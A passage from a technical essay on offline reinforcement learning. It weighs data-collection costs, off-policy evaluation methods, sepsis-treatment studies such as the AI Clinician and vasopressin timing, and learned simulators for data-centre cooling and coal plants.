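An online episode can cost less than a demonstration, though. Kalashnikov and colleagues' robots practised overnight with nobody there, while a demonstration always needs a demonstrator. If online and test episodes cost $2 and demonstrations $5, online learning costs $40,000 and the first plan based on records costs $51,600. This reverses which plan is cheaper, even though the number of episodes is unchanged. Whether records save money on a single task depends heavily on whether the robot can practise and reset the scene by itself. That is fairly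 easy with a bin of objects, much harder with a folded shirt, and unacceptable when a mistake could injure someone.

Learning from records has a clearer cost advantage when the developer tries several designs. For three designs, an online learner that starts afresh each time costs $300,000 at $5 an episode. Using one set of records for all three, with 800 test episodes per design, costs $62,000. An online learner that stores its data, as QT-Opt did, would cost somewhere in between.

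### What records cost

Teleoperation also involves repeated real-world trials. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who may spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. The robot wears out and the staff need paying, as in online learning, but a competent person is in control. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that remote control is clumsy and often gives no sense of touch, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

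The quoted prices may even be too low. The newsletter *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* uses disclosures by AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, to estimate that the labour for one recorded hour costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan. The upper figure is more than twice the top market price, so some sellers may be losing money. Operators earn only 21 to 26 yuan an hour, so even the lowest estimate equals about ten hours of an operator's pay for each recorded hour.

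Collecting robot data requires other workers besides the operator. One company told the Fujian government (2026) that each robot in its data operation creates about three technical jobs, in labelling, algorithms and maintenance. Labelling can take a lot of work. The toilet-cleaning team labelled each video frame by hand with the part of the task it showed, and *RoboDojo*'s developers inspected all 1,800 of their recordings. Neither task produces the rewards that offline reinforcement learning needs, so unless a sensor can supply them, somebody has to watch the episodes and score them.

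The cost of recording data is a poor guide to the cost of usable data, because processing can cost as much as recording or several times more. Video from a head-mounted camera costs as little as 40 to 50 yuan an hour to produce, and Li Yonglu, a robotics researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Yu that processing costs about as much again. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert who put the cost of preparing footage at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 to capture it. The two may have had different standards of preparation in mind.

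Poor records can also force developers to go back and collect more. Yu gives the example of a parcel-grasping robot whose operators worked in different styles, some slowly and hesitantly. The model hesitated too, stopping its arm halfway to the parcel. Training succeeded only after the fastest operator had recorded several hundred more demonstrations. Li also sees a conflict of interest, because a firm that sells data by the hour profits from recording the same scene many times, whereas a developer wants variety.

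### Access and ageing

A developer may not be allowed to reuse records. EconoTimes reports that buyers of made-to-order footage can demand exclusive rights, which may stop the seller from offering it to anyone else. In that case, only the buyer could use the $14,000 plan. Privacy also limits sharing. A recording of someone doing chores shows the inside of a home, and a hospital must get permission and remove patients' identities before it can release treatment histories. Both steps cost money even when the histories already exist.

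Records also go out of date. If the owner of a cooling plant replaces a chiller, the old logs describe a machine that is gone. They may still be good evidence about the pumps and the building, but a policy trained on them will be wrong about how much energy the new chiller uses. Records of people can go out of date even without new equipment. Gazi and colleagues point out that society and digital health technology change a great deal within a few years. The same prompt may have a different effect later, and an app may stop measuring some variables or start measuring new ones. The people in a new trial may also differ from those in the last one.

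Suppose such a change makes the robot's records useless every two years. The $54,000 plan then costs $27,000 a year for as long as the robot is in use. An online learner would also have to relearn after the change, but if it keeps learning during use, it collects the new data as it works. With a fixed policy, somebody has to notice that the records are out of date and pay for new ones.

### Logs that exist anyway

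The best reply to these objections is that many industries already record their operations for other reasons. A building's owner needs sensor readings for maintenance and energy bills, so a cooling plant's records are nearly free. The energy meter supplies the reward, so no one has to label the data. The logs accumulate during normal operation and already cover past summers, so no one has to wait through a summer to collect data on hot afternoons. The expense is the $4,000 row of the budget, plus the cost of cleaning the data and connecting the new controller.

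The reply mostly fails for new robot tasks. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but Potter notes that no comparable stock of good public data exists for robots. The industry is therefore building one at considerable expense. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* reports that Chinese cities had at least 30 facilities for collecting such data by the end of 2025. It is uncertain whether the investment will pay off. The robotics professor Alan Fern told Rest of World that using teleoperation and video to prepare robots for any surroundings was "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven".

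Even a plant's owner has to spend staff time, and perhaps waste electricity, to get records of settings that routine operation doesn't use. But adding a few weeks of planned variation to ten years of logs would still be much cheaper than collecting all the data from the beginning.

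## Judging a policy before it is run

After training a policy on records, a developer still has to find out how good it is. The developer of an image classifier can hold back some labelled pictures and count the mistakes on them. Holding back part of a cooling plant's logs helps much less, because the logs only show what happened under the operators' settings, and the new policy will often choose different ones. Running the policy would show how well it works, but a bad policy can cause damage during the test.

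*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made by one policy to estimate how well a different policy would perform. If it worked reliably, an owner could train, choose and approve a policy without running it on the plant.

### Estimating from another policy's records

The earliest methods used *importance weighting*, which counts a recorded episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely than the behaviour policy to act that way. If π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and β(a|s) is the behaviour policy's, an episode of T steps has the weight

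w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)

The estimate is the average of w × G over all the recorded episodes, where G is an episode's return.

Suppose that each episode is a single decision, and that in 100 episodes the operators chose setting A 80 times, with an average return of 10, and setting B 20 times, with an average return of 14. The new policy would choose each setting half the time. Each A record is therefore weighted by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each B record by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The estimated return is (80 × 0.625 × 10 + 20 × 2.5 × 14) / 100 = 12, which is halfway between 10 and 14, as it should be.

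The method is correct on average if β is known and the operators sometimes took every action the new policy would take, but it works poorly for long episodes. Suppose the new policy chooses a single action in each situation and the old controller matches it half the time. Over 20 steps, which is 100 minutes at a plant with five-minute readings, the chance of a complete match is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Episodes without a complete match have a weight of zero, so there is a 91% chance that 100,000 recorded episodes give an estimate of zero. If one does match, its weight is about 1,050,000. So if every episode earns 1, the estimate will almost always be either 0 or more than 10.

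*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns but makes it biased. Given a single episode, it returns that episode's result whatever the new policy is. If no episode matches the new policy, the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A useful check is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². In a data set of 1,000 episodes where 999 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4.

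Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mention capping the largest weights as another remedy, and note that all these ratios are awkward with continuous actions. Some newer methods avoid multiplying a long series of ratios by estimating how often each policy visits each state. But no form of weighting can help if the logs come from a controller that always takes the same action in the same state, because they contain no examples of the new policy's actions where it differs from the controller.

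*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) does without weights. It works like fitted Q iteration, except that the target for each record is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

with the new policy's own action in place of the one with the highest estimated value. The average of Q over the starting states in the records is then the estimate of the policy's return. Without the maximum, the method no longer picks out overestimates at every round. However, if the policy takes an action that the records lack, its value is still an extrapolation. The policy may also have learned to take that action because those very records made it look good, and evaluating it on them would repeat the mistake. Evaluating on separate records guards against flukes in the training data, but new logs from the same operators will have the same gaps.

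A developer can also fit a model that predicts the next state and the reward, then run the new policy inside it. This allows any number of trial episodes, but all of them are subject to the model's errors. Paine and colleagues expect these errors to be large when the policy takes camera images as input, because the model then has to predict images.

*Doubly robust* methods combine weights with estimated values. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over the records of

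V(s) + w × (r − Q(s, a))

where V(s) is the estimated value of the new policy's choice. Suppose the value function in the example has A right at 10 but puts B at 13 instead of 14. On its own, it would estimate the policy at 11.5. The second term adds 2.5 × 1 for each of the 20 B records, or 0.5 on average, and restores the correct answer of 12. The combination is right on average if either the weights or the values are right. If both are poor, which is the usual situation with long episodes and thin coverage, there is little to be gained from combining them.

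### Choosing settings from the records alone

Offline algorithms have settings, such as the weight of the penalty in CQL, that heavily affect the quality of the policy. Paine and colleagues objected that researchers chose these settings by running every candidate in the environment, which defeats the purpose of working offline. They tried to choose them using only the recorded data. On each of several simulated tasks, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms, ranked them from the data, and then ran each policy for 100 episodes to check the ranking.

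Training produced value estimates that were too high on every task. On tasks where a humanoid navigated by camera, the algorithm that made no attempt to stay near the behaviour policy produced the worst policies, though they appeared best by these estimates. Re-estimating the values with FQE helped a good deal. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was above 0.9 on most tasks for imitation and for an algorithm that stays close to the data, where 1 would mean an identical order. It remained low on the humanoid tasks for the algorithm that made no attempt to stay close.

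Paine and colleagues concluded that choosing settings offline was within reach. Picking the best of several policies is easier than estimating their exact values, because it only requires ranking them. But one of their main measures assumed that the developer could run the top five policies live and keep the best. They also left open how to choose FQE's own settings.

Two years later, *NeoRL*, a benchmark with less varied data, gave a much worse result. Its 52 tasks included industrial control, share trading and sales promotion. Qin, Zhang and colleagues collected the data from fairly steady, mediocre policies because, they argued, companies do not let their systems experiment. They also compared every algorithm with the controller that had produced the data, since an owner has no reason to switch to anything worse. The table gives average ranks among ten contenders, where 1 is the best.

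| Basis for choosing each algorithm's policy | Existing controller | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live runs | 4.88 | 5.04 | 2.19 |
| FQE | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.35 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 3.69 | 3.77 | 4.60 |

CQL was clearly the best when live runs were used to choose among its candidate policies, but it fell behind the existing controller when they were not. The controller was the same in every row, and its rank improved because the policies chosen for the other methods were worse. Both evaluation methods often failed to identify very bad policies and gave some of them high estimates.

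The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Paine and colleagues took many of their tasks from a collection whose data, according to Qin and colleagues, came from online training and so included plenty of exploration. Evaluating policies from records seems to work when the records are varied and the candidate policies stay close to the recorded behavior. The logs of a carefully run plant lack that variety, and the candidates will stay close to them only if the owner picks a cautious algorithm.

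### Live tests behind published results

Most researchers kept using live tests to choose settings, which is harmless in a simulator but makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) asked how the ranking of algorithms would change if an owner could test only a few policies. They used Qin and colleagues' released results to calculate the best score an owner could expect after testing a given number of randomly chosen candidates. For example, if three candidates would score 10, 20 and 60, testing one gives an average score of 30. Testing two gives a best score of 20 or 60, depending on the pair, with an average of 46.7.

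For a simulated hopping robot, the expected scores were as follows.

| Policies tested live | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 8 | (only 3 candidates) | 2,391 |
| 30 | (only 3 candidates) | 2,832 |

A paper that reported only the best result would show CQL 30% ahead of imitation. But an owner who could run only three tests would do better with imitation, so part of CQL's advantage came from trying 30 sets of settings instead of three. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found similar reversals on other robots and in finance and energy management.

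Their calculation assumes that one test is enough to measure a policy's true quality, but real tests are noisy. Jackson and colleagues removed that assumption in 2025. They found that many published results depended on undocumented live tuning, and they criticised methods that had a different range of settings for each task, since each was in effect several methods. Several of the model-based methods also used the true rule for when an episode ends, copied from the environment's code, which nobody would have for a real plant.

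Their evaluation has two stages.

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range, run each for a large number of episodes, and store the scores.
2. Draw eight of the 20 and simulate an owner who is choosing among them. Each test uses up one episode and reveals one stored score. A standard rule, the *upper confidence bound*, decides which policy to test next, favouring those that have done well or have had few tests. After each test, note the true average of the policy that currently looks best. Repeat the simulation 500 times.

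This gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes for each algorithm. No algorithm was consistently good across the nine data sets. ReBRAC came first at some number of test episodes on five data sets, and IQL did so on four. Three model-based methods ranked above sixth out of ten only on data sets for simulated walking and running, the kind of task their designers had used to develop them. On the other data sets, plain imitation beat them at every number of test episodes.

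More testing usually led to a better choice, but in some cases the choice got worse before it improved. Jackson and colleagues traced these dips to *distractor policies*, which have a mediocre average but an occasional excellent episode. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and seven others score 100 a fifth of the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of 60. If the owner tests the good policy and one distractor once each, there is a 20% chance that the distractor scores higher. If the owner tests all eight once, the chance that at least one distractor scores higher is 79%. Only repeated tests of the same policies correct the mistake, so an owner with a small budget can be better off training fewer candidates and testing each more often.

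### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound is good enough

An estimate alone is a weak reason to replace a working controller, because it may be too high by chance. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a stricter procedure, *high-confidence policy improvement*. The owner sets a minimum performance, such as the old controller's average, and an acceptable risk of error δ, such as 5%. The algorithm uses one part of the records to find a candidate policy and the other part to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ. It releases the candidate only if the bound is above the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, and the old controller stays in place.

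One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If the importance-weighted returns of n episodes lie between 0 and b, then with probability 1 − δ the true performance is at least

average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The problem is b, which grows with the largest possible weight. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the owner wants the bound within 0.05 of the average, with 95% confidence. The number of recorded episodes needed depends on how often the old controller matches the new policy.

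| Match at each step | Steps | Largest weight | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,050,000 | 660 trillion |
| 99% | 20 | 1.22 | 900 |

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it uses only the range of the data. Thomas and colleagues also gave versions that use the spread of the weighted returns and need far fewer episodes, though their guarantees are only approximate. Even with these, the middle row would need about a billion episodes.

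The last row suggests using the method in small steps. A policy that nearly always agrees with the old controller is easy to verify, so an owner can approve a small change, run it for a while, and use the new records to justify the next one. This gives up the chance of a large improvement in one step, and repeating it over several rounds amounts to cautious live learning.

Testing more candidates after a rejection also raises the chance that the owner will accept a worse policy. If 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the old controller and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The owner must either make each test stricter or use new data for each one.

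### Showing that failures are rare

A bound on average performance is of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters. For these, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate after a run of trials without failures. If a policy has a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an owner can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

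Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. At one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years. A thousand cars each making one trip a day could finish them in a month, but if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the cars would have had about 30 accidents by then. These accidents would count toward H_select, the term in the four-part account for harm done in selecting a policy.

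The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use. A cooling plant that takes a reading every five minutes collects more than 25,000 in a summer, but if all the hot readings come from one heatwave, they are closer to a single trial of how the policy copes with heat. Records of the old controller count only where it happened to act as the new policy would. If about one episode in a million matches, collecting 30,000 matching episodes would take about 31 billion recorded ones.

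### The AI Clinician and its critics

Medical treatment is the hardest case for all these methods. Gazi and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where a policy could be trained extensively on the real system or in a faithful simulator, such as the policy that beat champion players of the racing game *Gran Turismo* after training entirely in simulation. A hospital cannot let a policy experiment freely on patients, and nobody has a simulator that predicts how a particular patient will respond to a drug, so researchers have only existing patient records to work from.

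The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and doctors raise it with fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy called the AI Clinician on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and the reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise.

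Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 versions of their policy and kept the one with the highest lower bound on estimated performance, calculated by weighted importance sampling. In a separate set of hospitals, they found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the policy recommended. This looked like strong evidence for the policy, and the study attracted much attention.

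Gottesman and colleagues raised several objections in 2018 and 2019. One was that the effective sample size can be very small. As treatment goes on, fewer patients have received exactly what the policy would have given, so a data set of thousands may contain only a handful of informative cases. Another was that the records might omit things that influenced the doctors. They also pointed out that patients whose doses match a policy's recommendations can survive more often even if the policy is useless. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a policy that recommends small doses for everyone differs most from the doctors on the patients who were most likely to die anyway.

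In 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the policy's recommendations for individual patients. They questioned advice that a good average could hide, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy's use of four-hour time steps may partly explain such advice, since a patient in septic shock can deteriorate a great deal in that time.

### When to start vasopressin

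The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, in the medical journal JAMA), addresses a narrower question, when to start vasopressin. Doctors usually give norepinephrine as the first vasopressor in septic shock and often add vasopressin as a second, but they disagree about the timing. The study trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with short-term signs of recovery, such as a lower dose of norepinephrine.

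The researchers tested the resulting rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

Using weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 units higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 Californian patients held back from training, the difference was 15 units (interval −48 to 129), so the result for that group was inconclusive on its own.

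Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared mortality between hours in which doctors did what the rule recommended and hours in which they did not, adjusting for the patients' recorded condition. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81). An effect of that size would be a large benefit, reducing a 40% risk of death to about 35%.

This comparison counts hours instead of whole treatments because complete matches are scarce, but matches are still limited. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin when the rule also recommended it for them, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. At least 5,700 of the patients at the other hospitals never received the vasopressin that the rule would have given them, so any estimate of how they would have fared with it is extrapolated from other patients.

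The most serious threat to the result is the problem in the airline-ticket example, where the records left out the holidays. Medical researchers call it *confounding*. A doctor might start vasopressin early because the patient is under close watch, and the close watch might be what saves the patient. The records left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues measured their exposure to this problem with an *E-value*, which is the strength of hidden association that could explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1 (or its inverse, if it is below 1), the formula is

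E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here that gives a risk ratio of 0.9, whose inverse is 1.11, so E is 1.46. A hidden factor that made agreement with the rule and survival each about 46% more likely could therefore account for the whole effect. A factor of that size is easy to imagine in a condition as varied as septic shock.

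Two checks for false associations found none, which counts in the study's favour. But the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, with two-hour steps, or with equal weight on every part of the reward. None of these choices has an obviously correct answer, so the result is fragile. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

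Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, use the study to illustrate how clinicians should read such work. They point out that the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 each time the norepinephrine dose falls. Without discounting, 21 reductions would outweigh a death. The policy also uses only the patient's current measurements, so it can treat a patient whose blood pressure is low but rising the same as one whose pressure is low and falling.

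Murray and colleagues also think the rule was compared with weak alternatives. The study used simple rules such as starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, when current practice would suggest a dose nearer 0.25. The benefit is also larger than earlier trials would suggest. In pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. Murray and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is useful for generating hypotheses but cannot replace a prospective test. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah similarly said that the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

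### Further records and a trial

More retrospective studies have not settled when to start vasopressin. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports that patients who started it at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, but attributes this to how ill they already were, not to the timing. A 2026 clinical review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, leans toward starting earlier, citing the JAMA study and older trials, but calls the best timing uncertain.

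de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Among patients whose doctors departed from the protocol, 47% of those who started vasopressin too early developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 13% of those who did not receive it when they should have. The learned rule's median starting dose was 0.20, so more than half of its starts would have counted as too early at this hospital. However, the early group had only about 19 patients, and their doctors may have started early because something already worried them. The study warns against reading its results as cause and effect.

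A randomised trial can separate vasopressin's effect from doctors' reasons for giving it. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe one at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. Each hospital switches every month between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4. Both doses fall within ordinary practice, and doctors can depart from them for any patient, so the experiment adds little risk. Enrolment began in February 2024 and was due to end in July 2025. The plan called for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%.

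The trial compares two fixed thresholds, so it can show whether starting earlier helps but not whether the learned rule does. Testing the rule would probably take more patients. If the rule's odds ratio of 0.81 were entirely real and applied to the same 33% risk, the death rate would fall to about 28.5%, a smaller difference than this trial was designed to detect.

Live learning is further along in areas of medicine where a poor decision does little harm. Gazi and colleagues cite several clinical trials from 2024 and 2025 that used reinforcement learning to personalise health support, and describe the results as promising. Developers of these systems can learn by trial and error, but those working on sepsis treatments have to rely on patient records or ask for a full clinical trial.

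## The argument from the effort of building simulators

Nobody has a simulator of a patient, but the owner of a building or a machine can often have a simulator of it made. Kumar's third claim is that records make building a simulator unnecessary. The argument has four premises.

1. Training in a simulator keeps partially trained policies off the real system, just as training on records does.
2. An accurate simulator is expensive to build, calibrate and keep up to date.
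3. Where the simulator is wrong, the policy learns the wrong thing and takes it to the real system.
4. Records come from the real system, so they already reflect how it behaves.

Therefore a developer who has records can train just as safely with less work and fewer errors.

The first premise is a concession, because it means that records are no safer than a simulator during training. The choice between them therefore depends on effort and accuracy. The fourth premise is true, but only for the actions that people took. A simulator can predict the outcome of any action, though the prediction may be wrong.

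### Three kinds of simulator

The simplest simulator of a server room is a single equation:

T′ = T + Δt × (P − Q) / K

T is the air temperature now and T′ is the temperature after Δt seconds. P is the heat that the servers give off and Q is the heat that the cooling removes, both in kilowatts. K is the energy, in kilojoules, needed to warm the room by 1°C. If P is 600, Q is 590 and K is 10,000, the room warms by 300 × (600 − 590) / 10,000, or 0.3°C, in five minutes.

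For a *hand-built physics simulator*, engineers write such equations themselves and calculate K from the room's size and the materials in it. Detailed versions divide the room into many small volumes and compute the airflow between them. Someone then has to enter the position of every rack and vent, and update the model when the racks move.

One wrong number in a simulator can make a policy unsafe. If the engineers set K to 15,000, the simulated room warms by only 0.2°C in five minutes and takes 75 minutes to get from 24°C to 27°C, while the real room takes 50. A policy trained in this simulator learns to leave the fans on low for 25 minutes longer than is safe. Researchers call such differences between simulation and reality the *sim-to-real gap*.

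Engineers can also *calibrate* a simulator, which means keeping the equations but adjusting numbers such as K until the output matches the logs. This works only if the temperature in the logs changes. If the old controller always removed exactly as much heat as the servers gave off, every value of K would fit equally well. Logs with little variety therefore hamper calibration as well as offline learning, but calibration needs much less variety, because one afternoon with a failed fan might be enough to determine a single unknown number.

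A *learned dynamics model* replaces the equations with a neural network fitted to the records. Nobody has to write down the physics, but the fitting must determine thousands of numbers, and the network's predictions can be absurd outside the recorded conditions. Researchers call large, general models of this kind *world models*, and many of them predict video.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that researchers rarely train policies on real power systems, and do so mainly where the risk is low, as in managing a building's energy use. For the grid, researchers mostly use simulators or data. Su and colleagues warn that inaccurate simulators can lead to unsafe actions, and point out that some of the data sets come from simulation models, so learning from those data sets still depends on someone having built a simulator.

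### A server room without a simulator

The data-centre project of Zhan and colleagues provides the strongest support for doing without a simulator. They thought a faithful simulator impractical for two main reasons. The temperature in each part of a server room changes constantly, depending on which servers are busy and where they stand. Existing simulators based on fluid dynamics also need painstaking calibration and still leave a large sim-to-real gap.

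The records were also limited. One room had about 180,000 entries over 20 months, and the other had about 140,000 over 15 months. Common benchmarks often provide a million entries for much simpler tasks. The old controllers had seldom changed their temperature targets, so the logged fan speeds and valve openings varied little.

Zhan and colleagues made up for this with some knowledge of physics. One network compresses the sensor readings and commands into a shorter description of the room. Its structure links each sensor to its neighbours and to the cooling units that affect it. Two more networks predict how the description changes, one going forward in time and the other going backward. Training penalises any disagreement between them:

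penalty = (f + g)²

where f is the predicted change from this step to the next and g is the predicted change back again. If f is 0.3 and g is −0.3, the penalty is zero. If g is −0.1, it is 0.04. This condition is called *time-reversal symmetry*. (Heat doesn't flow backward in a real room. The condition only requires two predictions about the same step to agree.)

The penalty is useful because the software can compute it for actions that nobody has tried. The policy is trained to maximise

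λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − penalty

where a is the recorded action and λ sets the weight of the estimated value. The middle term keeps the policy near what the old controllers did, and the last steers it away from actions for which the two predictions conflict. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both networks could be wrong in the same way. But when the researchers removed the symmetry condition in tests on real equipment, the policy saved less energy at both low and high server loads.

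They introduced the policy in stages during 2024. They first chose among candidate policies by estimating their performance from the records and inspecting their commands without sending them to the equipment. The data centre's operator then let the policy run four cooling units in each room, while the old controllers ran the others. After that went well, the policy controlled six units and finally all 10 or 11. The software averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden jumps.

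The table shows the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers.

| | Old controllers | Policy on 4 units | Policy on 6 units | Policy on all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.32–4.42 | 3.62–3.68 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| Room B | 6.03–6.04 | 5.16–5.19 | 5.06 | 4.85 |

The savings were 14 to 21%. The policy tended to run the fans more slowly and open the cold-water valves a little wider. Since fan power rises with the cube of speed, a fan that runs 10% slower uses 27% less power. The air in front of the servers stayed below its limit of 25°C throughout the 2,000 hours (about 83 days) of operation.

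The comparison is partly imprecise because the figures for the old controllers come from two days in May and those for all units come from the autumn. However, the ratio also fell clearly from one day to the next when the policy took over. Opening the valves wider could also have shifted energy use to the chillers. The researchers found no noticeable change in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but this check did not include the chillers' own electricity use.

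The argument is stronger because the savings are small. With the policy on all units, each room's cooling used about 4 to 7 kilowatts less, which is worth roughly $3,500 to $6,100 a year at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A detailed simulator of one room could hardly pay for itself unless it served many rooms. The research needed to make use of the logs also cost money.

### What the test facility replaced

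Zhan and colleagues trained the policies for the two production rooms on those rooms' own logs, without needing their 22-server test facility. They needed the facility to test whether their method was better than others, because violations were unacceptable in the production data centre.

They ran seven methods there for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. CQL and an older cooling method saved energy but let the air get too warm. The researchers' own method used the least energy without exceeding the limit. They also tested different penalty weights for overheating there, up to ten times the original, and all of the resulting policies kept the air below the limit.

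So the project supports the claim that a developer can train a policy without a simulator, but it does not show that a developer can do without any stand-in, because the facility let bad policies fail with little consequence, as a simulator often does. A second data centre could adopt the finished method and skip this step, but its owner would be relying on the earlier tests.

The results of those tests apply only partly to production rooms. The facility's cooling unit had its own compressor and took one temperature setting every two minutes, whereas the policy in a production room sent up to 22 commands every five minutes. The facility's 61 days of records also covered a wider range of conditions than the production logs, which Zhan and colleagues say made learning easier for the existing algorithms. A method that overheats 22 servers after learning from varied data is a poor candidate for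 a large room with narrow data. It is less certain that a method that works on 22 servers will also work in the large room, and the evidence that it does comes from the staged trial, which covered one commercial data centre.

### Coal plants and a simulator made from logs

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project with the same lead researcher, aimed to burn coal more efficiently in power stations. Most modern units already convert 90 to 94% of the coal's energy, but an improvement of half a percentage point in a 600-megawatt unit saves over 4,000 tons of coal a year. The researchers considered an accurate physical simulator impossible because some parts of the boiler are too hot for sensors and the chemistry of the coal varies.

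They therefore fitted a simulator to one to two years of plant records, leaving out older ones because equipment wears and changes. They reduced the data from more than 800 sensors to 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 controls. The simulator was a neural network whose three parts followed the plant's process of grinding coal, burning it and making steam. Its prediction error was less than half that of a standard network for sequences. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in ordinary operation, but weak evidence that it is accurate for settings the operators never used.

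The system treated the simulator's output with caution:

1. It added small random changes to the simulator's input several times. If the output varied a lot, it discarded the prediction as unreliable.
2. It estimated how common the remaining combinations of state and action were in the records.
3. It reduced the reward for the uncommon ones.
4. It trained the policy on real records together with the simulated data that survived.

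The reduction in step 3 was

r′ = r / (1 + κ × (l − p))

where p measures how common the combination is, l is the threshold below which the reduction applies, and κ sets its strength. If κ is 1 and p is 1 below the threshold, the reward is halved.

Four large Chinese power stations used the system, which recommended settings for human operators to apply. In before-and-after tests lasting 1 to 1.5 hours at one station, efficiency rose by up to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48% at three levels of output. A change in the coal or the weather could account for part of the gain. Because operators made the adjustments, the safe results are also weaker evidence about the policy alone.

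DeepThermal mostly automated the building of a simulator rather than avoiding it. Nobody wrote equations for the furnace, but engineers selected and merged the sensor data, designed the network around the plant and devised tests for untrustworthy predictions. They also planned to collect new data and retrain every few months. The effort moved from modelling physics to preparing data, and the policy could still learn the wrong behaviour from the simulator's errors.

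IQL and CQL have no simulator, since they never predict the next state. The 2025 data-centre method falls in between, because it fits a model of the room but uses it to describe states and check actions, not to generate experience. Kumar's claim is therefore literally true for some offline methods, but for methods like DeepThermal it is true only if "building" means building by hand.

### Practice inside a fitted model

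DeepThermal is an example of *model-based offline learning*. The general procedure is as follows.

1. Fit several networks to the records, each predicting the next state and the reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act in this model for a few steps.
3. Lower the reward for steps on which the networks disagree.
4. Train the value function and the policy on the generated steps, usually mixed with real ones.
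5. Repeat with the new policy.

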